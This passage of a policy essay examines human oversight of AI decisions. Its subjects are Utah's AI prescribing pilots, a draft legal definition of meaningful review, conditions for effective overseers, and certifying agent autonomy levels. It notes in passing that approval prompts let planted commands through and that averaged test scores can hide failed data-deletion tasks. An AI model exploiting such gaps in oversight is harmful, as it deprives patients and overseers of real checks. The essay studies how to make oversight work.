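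Even for acne, the pilot's targets allow a lot of uncertainty. If physicians agreed with exactly 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of disagreement could be anywhere from about 2 to 11 percent. If none of 100 patients had a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, and if none of 500 did, it could be as high as 0.6 percent. These limits assume a random sample, but the first people to download a prescribing app may be younger or healthier than later users. This uncertainty is probably acceptable for a skin cream, but the same targets would be a poor standard for a drug that could kill someone.

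Later samples may add information slowly. The two earlier stages last at least 12 weeks, which leaves about 40 weeks of the pilot. The AI would have to issue about 330 prescriptions a month for a 10 percent sample to reach 300 cases in that time.

The rate of agreement between doctors and an AI also depends on how the company counts it. Utah's earlier pilot, which began in January 2026, lets Doctronic's AI renew existing prescriptions. Physicians check the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. If that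 physician asked for more information, a second one reviewed the case, and at least one of the two approved in 97 percent of cases. Nolla's 95 percent target lies between these two figures, so a system with similar results would pass or fail depending on which figure the state used.

These figures come from Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has started an independent review. They also cover only the renewals that the AI recommended, so they don't show whether it was right to hold back the other 28 percent.

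In April 2026, Utah's medical board urged the state to suspend the renewal pilot despite these arrangements, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that the AI has to pass complex or conflicting cases to a physician, and that patients and pharmacists can ask for a human review at any time. These safeguards only help if a case looks doubtful to someone, so they can miss mistakes that look routine.

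Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* quotes Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy, who considers most of the drugs in the renewal pilot low-risk but warns about "scope creep". In her experience, one approval for AI in healthcare can quickly lead to much wider use than first planned. A written limit on scope helps only if the state asks for new evidence before changing it.

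### What counts as review

In November 2026, Utah published a draft law that would set a much stricter standard for human review. The draft defines "meaningful review" as a licensed provider's evaluation of the specific output for the specific patient before the output takes effect, and it requires that the provider have the authority to change or reject the output (Nonalgorithmic, *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement*, 2026).

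Checking only a sample wouldn't count, nor would checking outputs after they reach the patient or letting them go ahead unless the clinician stops them. In Baum and Laux's terms, the reviewer has to be a gate rather than a switch. The draft also rules out review by someone who has too many outputs, too little time or too little information to judge them. That would exclude many of the approvals described in earlier sections.

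Under this definition, only the first 100 acne patients would get meaningful review. The later stages could continue only under a temporary agreement with the state like the one Nolla has now. That seems a fair way to treat sampling, because reviewers can use a sample to estimate how often a system makes mistakes, but sampling doesn't protect patients whose prescriptions nobody checked.

The draft comes closer than the EU rules to requiring a record of how people divide the work. Hospitals would have to write down, for each AI tool, which patients they use it on, who may act on its output and when a clinician must review or overrule it. But this would be a record of the hospital's policy, which could stay the same even if a doctor stopped using a tool for, say, patients with several illnesses.

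### Whether oversight makes bad systems acceptable

Ben Green, who examined 41 policies on government use of algorithms, objects to relying on human oversight at all. He argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, so requiring oversight can do harm. An agency that would struggle to justify a flawed algorithm can point to the official who has the final say. The public feels reassured, and the official takes the blame for mistakes they had little chance of catching. Green wants agencies to show, before they use an algorithm, that it is suitable and that people can oversee it in the proposed way.

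Much of the evidence on automation bias and permission prompts supports him. Selective delegation also creates a new form of the problem, because "our staff handle the difficult cases" sounds even more reassuring than "a person signs off on everything", yet it could be true even if nobody looks at the cases that staff hand over to the automated system.

Sterz and colleagues respond by asking when oversight works. They propose that an overseer is effective if they meet four conditions:

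- Causal power: they can really change the outcome. A broken stop button doesn't count.
- Epistemic access: they know enough about the situation to see the risk and what would reduce it.
- Self-control: they can choose an action and carry it out. Someone whose mind inevitably wanders during a dull shift lacks this.
- Fitting intentions: they want to reduce the risk.

The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County who caught wrong scores had both causal power (they could act on the errors) and epistemic access (they understood enough to recognize them). The people who approved planted commands could have refused, but they often understood little of what they were looking at.

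The conditions are useful for divided work because the same person can meet them for some cases and not others. The Maastricht controllers, for example, could intervene in any flight but paid less attention to the automated ones. An organisation should therefore assess oversight separately for retained and delegated cases.

This reply answers the claim that oversight can't work, but the evidence Green wants is still needed. The bail judges appeared to meet all four conditions, and their weakness became clear only when researchers compared their results with the algorithm's. So in practice, someone has to measure whether the overseer improves decisions. The conditions mainly help explain why the overseer does or doesn't.

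### Setting an agent's autonomy in advance

Developers could also limit what users can hand over. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, argues that an AI agent's autonomy is a design choice, separate from how capable it is. Developers can require even a very capable agent to ask before every action. The essay defines five levels of autonomy by the role left to the user.

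| User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|
| Operator | Plans and directs the work, and calls on the agent for help |
| Collaborator | Shares planning and tasks with the agent, and can take over |
| Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads |
| Approver | Signs off on important actions and helps when the agent gets stuck |
| Observer | Watches, with only an emergency off-switch |

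Selective delegation is most natural for a collaborator. In the essay's example, the user has the agent read and summarise reports but forms the hypotheses themselves. An approver has less say over the division of work, and the essay acknowledges the risk that approval becomes a rubber stamp. An observer can't keep or override individual cases, so an agent at that level would be difficult to use for hiring or credit scoring under Article 14.

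The essay proposes that an outside body, such as a government agency or a non-profit, issue each agent a certificate stating the highest level at which it may operate. The certificate would cover a particular model with particular tools in a particular setting, and the developer would have to renew it if any of these changed. This would prevent a safe record with one set of tools from justifying the use of another.

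To find an agent's level, testers would first have it attempt a set of tasks alone. If it didn't reach a chosen success rate, they would repeat the test with a user who gives approvals, then with one who also gives advice, and so on until it did. Because the testers choose the tasks, they can include the kinds of work that users normally keep. This helps with the coverage gap, much as the air traffic control exam does.

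But an average success rate could hide the failures that matter most. If the pass mark is 90 out of 100 and ten of the tasks involve deleting data, an agent could fail all ten and still qualify for the highest level. A single level for a whole agent is also too coarse. Most users of coding agents would probably like to be observers while the agent formats files and operators when it works on a live database. Certificates could set a level for each kind of action, though that would make them more complicated to test and enforce.

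### Who should set the allocation rule

Operators, machines and organisations can each decide who handles which case, and the choice affects both who is accountable and which cases go untested.

| Who sets the rule | Who is accountable for it | Likely coverage gap |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The operator, though often without a record of reasons | Cases that most operators prefer to keep |
| Machine | Whoever built it or set its threshold | Small if it records an answer for cases it declines |
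| Organisation | Whoever approved the rule | Everything that the rule excludes |

When operators choose, it is easy to name who made the decision, but accountability may distort their choices. Nonalgorithmic describes an experiment in which 652 adults judged a malpractice case against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 56 percent sided with the patient when no AI was used, and 73 percent when an AI had flagged the bleed. The latter figure fell to 49 percent when they learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms. A radiologist who fears a lawsuit might therefore follow a flag they think is wrong, or prefer not to use AI on the scan. Utah's draft would partly address this by stating that neither using AI nor declining to use it is in itself a breach of the standard of care.

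Free choice has one advantage for testing, which is that one operator may hand over a kind of case that another keeps. Maastricht controllers divided the same flights in different ways, and PRAIM's researchers could correct their results because radiologists with different habits read similar examinations. An organisation can learn from such differences if it records, for each case, whether the system was available, whether anyone used it and who decided. The gap in evidence is most serious for cases that every operator keeps.

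A machine that declines cases by a fixed threshold is more consistent, and an auditor can rerun the rule. But if the machine is confident and wrong, no person receives the case. Whoever set the threshold seems responsible for such a mistake, though an injured patient or rejected applicant may struggle to find out who that was.

An organisation's rule is the easiest to inspect because it is written down before the cases arrive. Nolla's agreement with Utah bars the company from using its terms of service to limit its liability for physical harm from the AI's prescriptions. Utah's draft would go further by treating anyone who controls a system that acts before a clinician's review as a healthcare provider whom patients can sue. Nonalgorithmic notes that this might include a hospital that only configures such a system.

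The drawback of a fixed exclusion is that the machine never decides the excluded cases, so years of good results on other cases don't reduce the uncertainty about how it would handle them. If the AI in Utah treats 10,000 people with mild acne without a serious mistake, the state will still have no results from the AI treating severe acne. An organisation that might later lift an exclusion can start shadow runs on the excluded cases while people still decide them, and have someone who hasn't seen the machine's answers judge a random sample.
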